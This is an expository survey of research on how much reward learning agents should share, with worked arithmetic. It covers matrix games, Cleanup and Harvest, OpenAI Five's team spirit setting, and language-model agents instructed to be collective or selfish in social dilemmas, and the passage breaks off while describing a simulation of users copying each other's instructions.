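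Green mushrooms are therefore the better choice even for an agent that shares none of its reward. Agents that began training in a full group never learned this and ate almost only red ones, because the benefit of green ones came many steps later. Agents that began training alone did learn it, since a lone agent gets both points from a green mushroom. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward in this game. When Willis and colleagues mixed cooperating and defecting policies, the total was highest with one defector, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

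In Commons Harvest, seven agents gathered fewer apples than one agent did alone, even at low retained shares. With equal sharing, all seven would have done better if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner. The estimate therefore shows where these learners did best, but their best result was well below the best possible.

The researchers also trained new groups from policies that an agent had learned alone, so that there was no selfish equilibrium to escape. These groups learned to cooperate even when agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though more slowly. Groups that shared nothing did not learn to cooperate. In both games, groups did best at the estimated level and slightly worse with equal sharing, perhaps because shared rewards make it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions earned.

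The estimated level thus depends on the learning algorithm and the starting point, unlike the level of a matrix game, which depends only on the game's payoffs.

### When agents' positions differ

Sharing reward equally can waste some of it on agents whose behaviour doesn't affect the giver. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player prisoner's dilemmas. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides a benefit of 3. In the first game, the other two players split the benefit. In the second, the players form a ring and the whole benefit goes to the next player.

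With equal sharing, the self-interest level is 3/5 in both games. In the ring, however, each player can keep 3/4 of its reward if it gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits it. A player that cooperates then gives up a reward of 1, of which it would have kept 3/4, and gains 3/4 from its neighbour, a quarter of the neighbour's benefit of 3. Players must give away more under equal sharing because half of what they give goes to a player who cannot benefit them in return.

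The table applies the paper's method to larger groups with the same payoffs. It gives the largest share that every player can keep.

| Who affects whom | 10 players, equal sharing | 10 players, best unequal sharing | 100 players, equal sharing | 100 players, best unequal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player affects one neighbour | 25% | 75% | 2.9% | 75% |
| All affect all, near neighbours most | 25% | 44% | 2.9% | 43% |
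| All affect all equally | 25% | 25% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| One central player and each of the others affect each other | 25% | 25% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Large groups can therefore cooperate while sharing little, as long as each agent depends on only a few others. The central player in the last row can't share so little, because it must motivate all the others from its own reward.

To find the best transfers in general, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program calculates how much of its reward each player should give to each other player so that the smallest share any player keeps is as large as possible. The shares a player keeps and gives away must add up to its whole reward, and cooperating must be at least as good for each player as defecting, whatever the others choose. With n players, this second requirement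 adds n·2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, so the method suits only small groups. On a laptop, it took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

Unequal transfers can also support different roles for different players. In one of the paper's examples, the total reward is highest when exactly two of three players cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. If the players choose the defector in advance, unequal transfers can make each player's role its dominant strategy, but the player that gives away the most then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

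The best transfers may not seem fair. Suppose one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are three times the other's, so joint cooperation brings 9 to the first player and 3 to the second. Each can keep half of its own reward. The second player needs only an eighteenth of the first player's reward as a motive to cooperate, but the first can't keep the rest of the half it gives up, because it would then prefer to defect. If the second player receives this surplus, both end up with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest giving it instead to a "lawyer", an extra player who pays it out only to those who cooperated. In their example, this could leave the two players with 8 and 4.

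### Who would agree to share

Two selfish players who expect each other to defect in the prisoner's dilemma should both accept the transfers, since each then gets 3 instead of 1. In Chicken, a player who expects its partner to give way can get 4 without an agreement but only 3 with one. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that in games like this, some players will have beliefs that make signing irrational.

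In a larger group, an agent might also gain by refusing to sign while the others do, because it would still benefit from their cooperation. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) avoids this by giving every agent a veto, so that one refusal cancels the contract for all. Its contracts attach payments to particular actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a defector might have to pay 1.5 to a partner who cooperated. With the payoffs used here, the defector would get 2.5 instead of 4 and the partner 1.5 instead of 0, so both players would do better to cooperate.

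Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the whole state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they reach the highest possible total reward whenever they act rationally at every stage. However, the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain. It offers the others only what they would get without a contract, which is enough for them to accept. Writing these contracts also takes more work than setting a single retained share, because they must specify payments for many situations.

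In simulation, agents can't break their promises under either scheme, because the software changes the rewards directly. For other settings, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, "smart contracts" that pay out automatically on a blockchain, and programs that act for the agents and can be inspected by the other parties, as ways to enforce such promises. All of these methods require something that agents can transfer and value equally, such as money. The same methods could also help sellers form a cartel.

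### Learning whom to share with

Agents that cannot sign a contract may still decide from moment to moment whom to reward. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents called LASE that give part of each reward to others, depending on how much the others have just helped them. Agent i gives agent j the fraction

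wᵢⱼ = [Q(actual actions) − average Q if j had acted as predicted] / [(n − 1)·(highest Q − lowest Q)],

where Q is agent i's estimate of its own future reward. The highest and lowest values are those that j could have brought about by acting differently while everyone else did the same. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

Agent i predicts what agent j will do by using its own view of the map to estimate what j can see, then computing what it would do itself in j's position. This does not require access to any other agent's reward.

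With two agents, suppose agent i expects a future reward of 10 if its partner cleans and 2 if it doesn't. If agent i puts the chance of cleaning at 25 percent, it predicts an average of 4, and a partner that cleans receives (10 − 4)/8, or 75 percent, of agent i's reward. If agent i puts the chance at 90 percent, the partner receives only 10 percent. LASE agents thus give more for help they did not expect, so the gifts shrink as a partner becomes more reliable.

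This probably explains why LASE agents don't cooperate fully in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under Kong and colleagues' simplified formulas, with their payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, agents have no incentive to raise their cooperation rate above about 83 percent. The trained LASE agents reached about 93 percent, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting.

In a version of Cleanup with four agents, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, but received the largest gifts. The group's equality score was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise total reward, although those agents earned more in total. Selfish learners scored 0.82 but earned almost nothing. With eight agents on a larger map, LASE groups earned 56.5, inequity-averse groups 20.8 and selfish groups 0.1. In a game about clearing snowdrifts, where selfish agents have more reason to help, LASE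 groups earned only slightly more than inequity-averse groups, 232.6 compared with 227.8.

### Protection against exploiters

Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent with three scripted agents in Cleanup. The LASE agent gave the most reward to the agent that always cleaned, less to the one that moved at random, and the least to the one that only picked apples.

They also placed the LASE agent with three selfish learners, and compared it with an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward in the same position. Both raised the group's reward to a similar level. The agent that maximised the total did all the cleaning and earned nothing. The LASE agent's gifts of reward led one of the selfish learners to clean, so the LASE agent was free to pick apples.

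This protects better than unconditional altruism does, but a scripted apple-picker is a fairly simple exploiter. The formula gives the largest gift to an agent that helps when agent i was certain it would do its worst, so a learner might gain by helping only occasionally, to keep expectations low. Kong and colleagues did not test opponents trained to exploit the rule.

The LASE agents also don't decide whether giving is worthwhile, because the formula sets their gifts. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the option of giving cannot by itself change a game's equilibria. An owner who could switch off an agent's gifts might be tempted to.

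### Methods from 2026

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed shares. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the announced one, and both agents use this difference to adjust their rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma where one agent repeatedly exploits the other, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and its victim gets 4, which makes cooperating the dominant strategy.

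Altmann and colleagues state that this does not guarantee agents will learn to cooperate. In their experiments agents usually did, about as well as with an older method in which they exchange tokens of a fixed value. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, cooperation mostly broke down among agents using fixed tokens but continued among those exchanging differences. A retained share has the same advantage, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the self-interest level unchanged. Exchanging differences depends on honest replies, because a false one can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong.

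Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use no reward transfers. Their agent sees only its own reward, and estimates its partner's as what it would expect to earn in the partner's place. It learns a benevolent policy, which adds this estimate to its own expected reward, and a competitive policy, which subtracts it. It switches between them according to how its partner behaves, as in tit-for-tat.

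A single agent of this kind led ordinary selfish learners to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected. The estimate makes sense only if both agents have the same actions and similar incentives, although their payoffs may differ in size. Morri and colleagues also restrict the method to two players, because in a larger group an agent may not know who defected or may be unable to punish the defector without also punishing others.

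## Teams that share reward in Dota 2 and Cleanup

In the previous section, groups that shared all their rewards equally did slightly worse than groups whose agents kept a little more for themselves. The same pattern appears in teams, even though their members win or lose together. OpenAI encountered it when training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system's players began with mostly individual rewards and shared more of them as they improved.

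### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero, and learned over ten months by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

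A win or a loss is weak evidence of which of those 20,000 decisions were good, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate results. All five heroes received the rewards for winning (5 points) and for destroying enemy buildings. Other rewards and penalties, such as 0.006 points for each unit of gold and a loss of 1 point for dying, applied only to the hero responsible.

These individual rewards can set teammates against each other, for example when two heroes could collect the same gold. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a setting that they call team spirit, τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero learns from

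rᵢ = (1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ·ρ̄.

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and when it is 1, all five receive the team average. If a hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6 points, it keeps 0.456 points at τ = 0.3 and each teammate gets 0.036. At τ = 1, all five get 0.12. Team spirit doesn't change the rewards for winning or destroying buildings, because every hero already receives those in full.

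The researchers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. A hero with some team spirit was therefore benevolent towards its teammates and competitive towards its opponents.

During the original ten months of training, the researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1. They later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in two months. For Rerun, τ also started at 0.3, and on day 13 they began raising it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun was already beating the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games, so they stopped.

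### Why a shared reward is harder to learn from

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted the heroes to act for the whole team (τ = 1), but they started with a lower τ because a hero that receives its teammates' rewards has more trouble telling what its own actions achieved, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If a hero makes a mistake just as a teammate wins a fight, the shared reward may go up, and the hero may learn to repeat the mistake.

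A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an action raises one agent's reward by δ, and each of the five agents' rewards also varies at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of σ. If the agent sees only its own reward, the ratio of signal to noise is δ/σ. If it sees the average of all five, the signal shrinks to δ/5. The noise shrinks too, because independent variations partly cancel out, but only to σ/√5. The ratio is now

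(δ/5) / (σ/√5) = δ/(√5·σ).

Full sharing thus cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of five, about 2.2, so an agent needs five times as many observations to estimate the action's effect equally well.

Partial sharing has a much smaller downside. With team spirit τ, a hero's own reward has weight 1 − 0.8τ and each teammate's has weight 0.2τ, which gives the following values.

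| Team spirit, τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Signal relative to noise (τ = 0 is 1) | Observations needed (τ = 0 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5 |

Most of the loss comes as τ rises from 0.8 to 1. In a real game it probably comes earlier, because heroes who fight side by side tend to do well or badly together, and variations that move together do not cancel out. If the random part were identical for all five heroes, full sharing would cut the ratio by a factor of five instead of 2.2, and τ = 0.3 would cut it by a quarter.

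The calculation covers only actions that affect the agent's own reward. When an action mainly benefits a teammate, an agent that receives only its own reward has no signal to learn from, and sharing reward provides one.

### What OpenAI measured

Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in smaller training runs of about a week. They rated the resulting players with TrueSkill, on a scale where a player who acts at random scores 0 and a player with an 8.3-point lead wins about 80 percent of games. A simple hand-written program that could defeat beginners scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

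Players with no team spirit (τ = 0) were the fastest to reach ratings below 125. Players at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those at 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. So the best amount of sharing rose as the players improved, which the researchers had expected. They also expect τ = 1 to be best late in training, but they did not test this.

The evidence for the early part is reasonable but thin. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat every run, and they estimated the normal variation between runs, about 2 rating points, from four runs with identical settings. A rating of 175 is also early in training for a system that eventually passed 250. Rerun beat OpenAI Five with τ = 0.8, so full sharing wasn't necessary to do so. Whether 0.8 is better than 1 remains unclear, because Rerun also avoided more than twenty changes to the game and the network that were made while the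 original system was training.

### Self, team and whole group in Cleanup

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested partial sharing in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. They divided six agents into three teams of two. The teams were not opponents, and all six agents used the same river and orchard. Each agent learned from

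ψ·(own reward) + φ·(team's average reward) + ω·(whole group's average reward),

where the three weights add up to 1. Radke and colleagues call this set of weights the agent's credo. They tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, always with the same weights for every agent, and trained each combination eight times.

The table gives the average reward per agent for the four combinations that they examined most closely.

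| Own reward, ψ | Team, φ | Whole group, ω | Average reward | Usual division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | 1 full-time cleaner, 1 part-time, 4 pickers |

Completely selfish agents did worst. Agents that shared everything did much better but earned about a quarter less than the best group, because four of the six became cleaners. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, two cleaners kept the river clean enough for four pickers. With these weights, each agent values every other agent's reward two fifths as much as its own, which is close to the level at which Willis and colleagues' agents began to cooperate in the same game.

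Even a cleaner that picks no apples receives more under the second set of weights (0.8 × 305.5, or about 244) than under full sharing (230).

Radke and colleagues illustrate each division of labour with one typical run, but the apple counts don't quite match the reported averages. Under full sharing, two pickers with about 700 apples each would give an average of 233, close to the reported 230.3. But four pickers with about 600 each, as in the second and third rows, would give 400, well above the reported 305.5 and 299.4. Some of the eight runs probably went less well than the typical one, so the groups may not have divided the work this efficiently in every run.

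### Teams inside the group

Agents that cared mostly about their own team, and not at all about the other teams, did nearly as well as the best group. Four of the five best combinations gave the team a weight of at least 0.6, including the one in which agents valued only the team average.

In the typical run with a team weight of 0.8, two of the teams each had one cleaner and one picker. The cleaner benefited from its work because it received a share of its partner's reward for picking apples. In the third team, both agents picked apples. When the team weight fell to 0.6, only one team clearly divided cleaning and picking between its agents. An agent in another team cleaned some of the time but also picked apples, and the four main pickers collected just over 400 apples each instead of about 600.

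Sharing within teams therefore produced enough cleaners, but it let the third team benefit from the other two without contributing. If all four pickers collect the same number of apples, each agent in the third team gets about 449 points after sharing, while the pickers in the other teams get about 269 and the cleaners about 180.

Radke and colleagues report high equality for the best combinations, but they measured it after sharing, which makes full sharing perfectly equal by definition. If agents share reward only in their training objective, the original rewards better reflect who gets the apples. The equality score for the original rewards is 0.67 with four equal pickers and two cleaners who pick nothing, but 0.33 with two pickers and four cleaners, so a little self-interest makes the apples more evenly distributed.

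### Cooperating with other teams in the prisoner's dilemma

Radke and colleagues also put 25 agents into five teams of five and had them play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Cooperating cost an agent 1 point and gave its partner 5. An agent could see which team its partner was on but not which individual it was. In the main experiment, one partner in five was a teammate.

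Selfish agents immediately learned to defect against everyone, and agents that shared everything learned to cooperate with everyone. Nearly all the agents that cared only about their team also learned to cooperate with everyone, including members of other teams. This is more surprising, because cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by 4, but cooperating with a member of another team lowers it by 1. Such an agent should therefore cooperate only with teammates and defect against everyone else.

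The researchers repeated this with three costs and three chances of meeting a teammate. Without knowing a partner's team, an agent that values only its own team's reward should cooperate if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least

2c/(b + c),

where c is the cost and b the benefit. At a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 this is one third, and only one of the nine settings met the condition. The team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five.

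Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing makes rewards less variable and that successful cooperation with teammates strongly reinforces cooperating in general. The agents may also have failed to learn that cooperating with other teams has a cost. One point lost to another team lowers the average of a five-agent team by 0.2, while the teammates' own games change it by much more. Poor credit assignment would then have helped the population by keeping agents from learning that defection was profitable. This explanation fits the finding that cooperation became less common as its cost rose. If it is right, better learners might stop cooperating with other teams.

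### Individual preferences about a shared task

Agents can also agree completely on the goal and still prefer different ways of reaching it. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare such a team to musicians who each have their own taste but play for one audience. Agent k learns from

α·(shared reward) + (1 − α)·(agent k's preference reward),

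where the preference reward is higher the more closely the agent follows its preferred way of acting.

Durugkar and colleagues first worked out when such agents can still do what is best for the team. Suppose an agent would gain g in preference reward by leaving the best joint plan, and the shared reward would fall by l. The agent stays with the plan if

α > g/(g + l).

If an agent would gain 1 by departing from the team's best plan and the team would lose 3, any α above 1/4 is enough to keep the agent on the plan. Preferences therefore need not harm the team's result, but nothing in this analysis suggests that they could improve it, because an agent with α = 1 already has every reason to follow the best plan.

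In one experiment, four predators on a 10 by 10 grid had to surround a prey on all four sides. They shared a reward of 1 for catching it within 100 steps and −1 for failing. The researchers searched for good values of the weight α over 34 training runs. The best values were low, about 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35 for the four predators. With these weights, the team caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest alternative took.

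In another game, four agents each chose one of 12 notes and had to form a valid chord. Only 48 of the 20,736 combinations were valid. With the best values of α, which were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, the team scored more than three times as high as a team whose agents optimized only the shared reward.

Unlike ordinary self-interest, these preferences can give an agent a partly correct solution to the task. Three of the four preferred strategies in the predator game could already catch the prey, and the agents learned to imitate their preferred strategies before training together. The preferences also provided feedback at every step, while the shared reward arrived only at the end of a chase.

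Helpful knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though. Agents with an intermediate α beat agents that valued only the shared reward even when the preferred strategy was to move at random, which does not catch the prey. Both did worse than agents with useful preferences. Durugkar and colleagues leave the difference between their theory and their results as an open problem.

### Preferences that fit an agent's role

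*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cars at a crossing without traffic lights. If both prioritize speed, they may collide, and if both prioritize safety, they both wait. It is better for one to prioritize speed and the other safety.

Their small mathematical example works in the same way. Each of two agents picks a number at random around an average that it can adjust. The team does best if the first agent's average is 1/2 and the second's is −1/2. Each agent also has two personal objectives, one that pulls its number towards +1 and another towards −1. Its preference is the weight it gives to each. Each agent maximises the team's reward plus its own weighted objectives.

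| Weights on +1 and −1, first agent | Weights on +1 and −1, second agent | Averages they settle on | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2 and −1/2 | −3/2 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 and −1/4 | −25/16 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0 and 0 | −7/4 |

The random variation alone lowers the result by 3/2, so −3/2 is the best possible result. Two agents with identical preferences do best with equal weights, which keep both agents too close to zero. If the agents swap the suitable preferences, each one's personal objectives conflict with the team's, and the result is worse than with identical preferences. The swap doesn't change how diverse the preferences are, so diversity helps only if each agent has the preference that suits its role.

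Two agents that maximised only the team's reward would also settle on 1/2 and −1/2, so the example does not show that personal objectives are better than none. Suitable preferences would bring the agents there faster, because they double the slope each agent climbs at the start, when both averages are zero.

Since a designer may not know which preference suits which agent, Wang and colleagues had agents learn their preferences during training. In a simple game, two agents had to cover two landmarks, and each learned to prefer a different one. They succeeded every time, while the best standard method, which gave every agent equal weights, succeeded 80 percent of the time. Learned preferences also did better than random or identical ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks. On a StarCraft map with eight units per team, learned preferences succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with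 80 percent for the standard method, and on a map with three units the two methods tied at 97 percent. Each task had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### A clearer signal or a better division of labour

Keeping some individual reward could help a team because each agent learns more easily what its own actions do, or because the agents divide the work better. The first reason seems more likely in Dota 2, where little or no sharing worked best while agents were still learning basic skills, and this advantage faded as they improved. Berner and colleagues did not report whether the amount of sharing changed the heroes' roles.

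In Cleanup the division of labour clearly changed, but the agents' incentives do not explain why full sharing produced too many cleaners. Each agent's reward was the group average, and with two cleaners each would have received about 305 instead of 230. The two pickers were also collecting an apple on about seven steps out of ten, which suggests there was plenty left for a third. Radke and colleagues describe the group as stuck in a poor arrangement and suggest the cause is credit assignment, which gets harder as more agents share a reward.

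Extending the noise calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose picking an apple adds 1 to an agent's own reward, and cleaning adds 1 to the reward of each of the other five agents. If each agent's reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two actions produce the following signals relative to the noise.

| Weights (own, team, group) | Signal from picking | Signal from cleaning | Average reward in the experiment |
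|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.41 | 2.04 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 249.8 |

Full sharing makes it hard to detect the benefit of picking but easy to detect that of cleaning, so too many agents may become cleaners. In the last row, picking has the clearest signal of the four, but cleaning has a weak signal and a small reward, and too few agents clean. The calculation is crude, since the value of cleaning depends on how dirty the river is and how many agents are picking, but it suggests that a poor learning signal can itself cause a poor division of labour. It also shows that a clear signal about an agent's own reward isn't enough, since completely selfish agents have the clearest one and do worst.

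Full sharing has worked well in games that need no division of labour. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best outcome is for everyone to do the same thing, it worked perfectly even with 25 agents. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, found a similar result in Harvest, where five agents must all avoid picking too many apples. The more the agents valued each other's rewards, the more apples the group collected, and simple sharing even beat methods designed to solve the credit assignment problem. Noise from four other agents was therefore not a serious obstacle in Harvest, so the need for different roles is a more likely reason why full sharing fell short in Cleanup.

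Another approach is to improve the signal and leave the objective alone. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that under a shared reward an agent can contribute little and still be rewarded for its teammates' success, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. A standard remedy, counterfactual credit, gives agent i the score

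Q(actual actions) − average Q if agent i had acted differently,

where Q is the estimated future reward of the whole team. The average covers the actions that agent i might have chosen, weighted by how likely it was to choose them, while the other agents' actions stay the same. Suppose the team expects 10 after agent i's action and would have expected 9 on average otherwise. The agent is then credited with 1, however well its teammates are doing.

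Xia and Herrmann tested this on four tasks in which small teams had to move into position while saving energy. They scored each method by how good a range of compromises it found between the two aims. On a task where three agents had to get into formation, the best method without counterfactual credit scored 1,975. Adding counterfactual credit raised the score to 2,179, and letting each agent also learn its own preferences raised it only to 2,196. The pattern was the same on the other tasks, with counterfactual credit accounting for 70 to 97 percent of the total gain. The methods differ in other ways too, so the exact shares are uncertain, but most of the improvement came without any agent valuing its own reward or preferences more highly.

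Ivanov and colleagues also found that the benefit of self-interest could depend on the learning algorithm. In one experiment, two agents had to collect food and water to survive, and could attack each other to steal supplies. With one type of algorithm, when the agents valued both rewards equally, one of them took nearly all the supplies. When each gave the other's reward half the weight of its own, both survived and their total reward was highest. With another type of algorithm, agents that valued both rewards equally both survived, and caring less about each other slightly lowered their total reward. The researchers repeated each experiment only three times, but the contrast suggests that self-interest helped the first pair avoid getting stuck in a poor strategy.

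Training agents in Cleanup to share all their reward, while using counterfactual credit, would test whether the weak learning signal is the main cause of the bad division of labour. If the agents settled on two cleaners, it would be, and they would not need to be partly selfish. If four of them still became cleaners, some individual reward would be useful for sorting the agents into roles. Radke and colleagues did not run this test, and Ivanov and colleagues tried such methods in Harvest but not in Cleanup.

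## Language-model agents instructed to be benevolent or selfish

In the earlier experiments, researchers wrote each agent's objective as a formula. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, usually plays a game without one. Its user tells it in words what to care about, and the result depends on how the model interprets those words. Nobody sets the weight w, so researchers have to infer the agent's attitude from its behaviour.

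A model also has tendencies from its training before it receives the instruction. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured these tendencies in a game where identical models could contribute tokens to their group. Without a manager or any communication, Claude agents cooperated 100 percent of the time, GPT-4o 99.7 percent, Gemini 96 percent, DeepSeek 64 percent, Grok 16 percent and Qwen never.

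How a game is described also affects how much models cooperate. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated social dilemmas without giving them an explicit goal. They described the games either in neutral terms or as a story with a moral side, such as two AI companies deciding whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more when there was a story. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rose from 33 to 76 percent, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0 to 8 percent. Cooperating more lowered GPT-4o-mini's payoff from 68 to 24, on a scale where 100 is the best payoff available in each round.

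Copies of one model may also vary less than people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma that people had previously played with their neighbours on a network. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average. On a regular grid, its agents' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people.

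### From an adjective to a strategy

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what could happen if many people gave their AI assistants such instructions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini the rules of a game and asked for strategies that each fitted one of eight adjectives. They grouped "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial" as the Collective attitude, and "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish" as the Selfish attitude.

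The model first described its strategy in words and then translated it into a computer program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had introduced this method for the two-player prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. The program can react to events during a game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next. The researchers can run hundreds of agents at once because they don't have to query the model before every move. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

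All three games last 20 rounds. Players choose between two actions, cannot communicate, and learn only how many of the others cooperated in each earlier round.

- **Public goods game.** Each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- **Collective risk game.** Each player again keeps or gives up 1 point. If at least half of the players give theirs up, everyone receives 2 points.
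- **Common pool game.** Players harvest a stock that grows back. Restrained players take half as much as intensive ones. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers fully each round, but if everyone harvests intensively at the start, nothing is left after the first round.

The researchers tested each strategy against every possible sequence of behaviour by three partners in a seven-round game. The table gives the share of these 5,461 situations in which the strategies cooperated.

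| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The same instruction produced different strategies from different models. In the public goods game, the average Collective strategy from Claude or GPT resembled cooperating if at least one of the three partners had cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's average strategy was closest to cooperating only if all three had.

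These percentages don't measure how often the agents would cooperate in play. Three quarters of the situations come just before the final round, because the number of possible histories grows fourfold with every round. Gemini's Collective strategies often defect in the final round of the public goods game, which lowers their percentage. Its Selfish strategies cooperate far more than the other models' in every round except the last, so the 14 percent figure understates how cooperative they are.

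In the common pool game, the adjective "collective" led all three models to produce strategies closer to the Selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who treats these words as synonyms could therefore get a much less restrained agent than intended.

### More selfish strategies in the group

Willis and colleagues then put strategies from a single model into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every possible mix of the two attitudes. They ran each mix 200 times with different strategies and scored the total reward on a scale from 0 percent (the lowest possible in the game) to 100 percent (the highest).

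In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies stayed high until the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40 percent, then dropped sharply. Groups of only GPT's Selfish strategies scored close to zero. The most typical of these strategies defects in the first round, cooperates only after at least half of the others do, and defects permanently after two bad rounds in a row. A group of its copies can therefore never start cooperating. Gemini's groups did well even when every member was Selfish. Selfish instructions thus did the least damage to Gemini, the model whose Collective strategies were the least cooperative.

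Gemini lost this advantage in the common pool game as groups grew. Its groups of four did well with any mix of strategies, but at 64 members even an entirely Collective group reached only 50 percent. Collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size.

In the collective risk game, a group can cooperate too much. The table shows the total reward per round for a group of 64 that needs 32 contributors.

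| Contributors | Total reward | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 75% |
| 32 | 160 | 100% |
| 31 | 33 | 0% |
| 0 | 64 | 24% |

Every contributor beyond the 32nd gives up a point that benefits nobody. All three models did best when only about half of the group had the Collective instruction, and entirely Collective groups wasted effort. But some excess is sensible when agents have no way to arrange who should contribute, because the group loses 1 point if it has one contributor too many and 127 points if it has one too few.

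### Users who copy successful users

The researchers next asked which instructions would spread if users copied each other. They simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Every generation had four steps:

1. **Play.** The simulation puts users' agents into random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in the other, until each agent has played four games. It converts each agent's total reward to a score between 0 and 1.
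2. **Imitation.** Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude.
3. **Mutation.** Each user's model has a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random, and so does each user's attitude.
4. **New strategy.** Anyone whose model or attitude has changed receives a random strategy from the 512 for the new combination.

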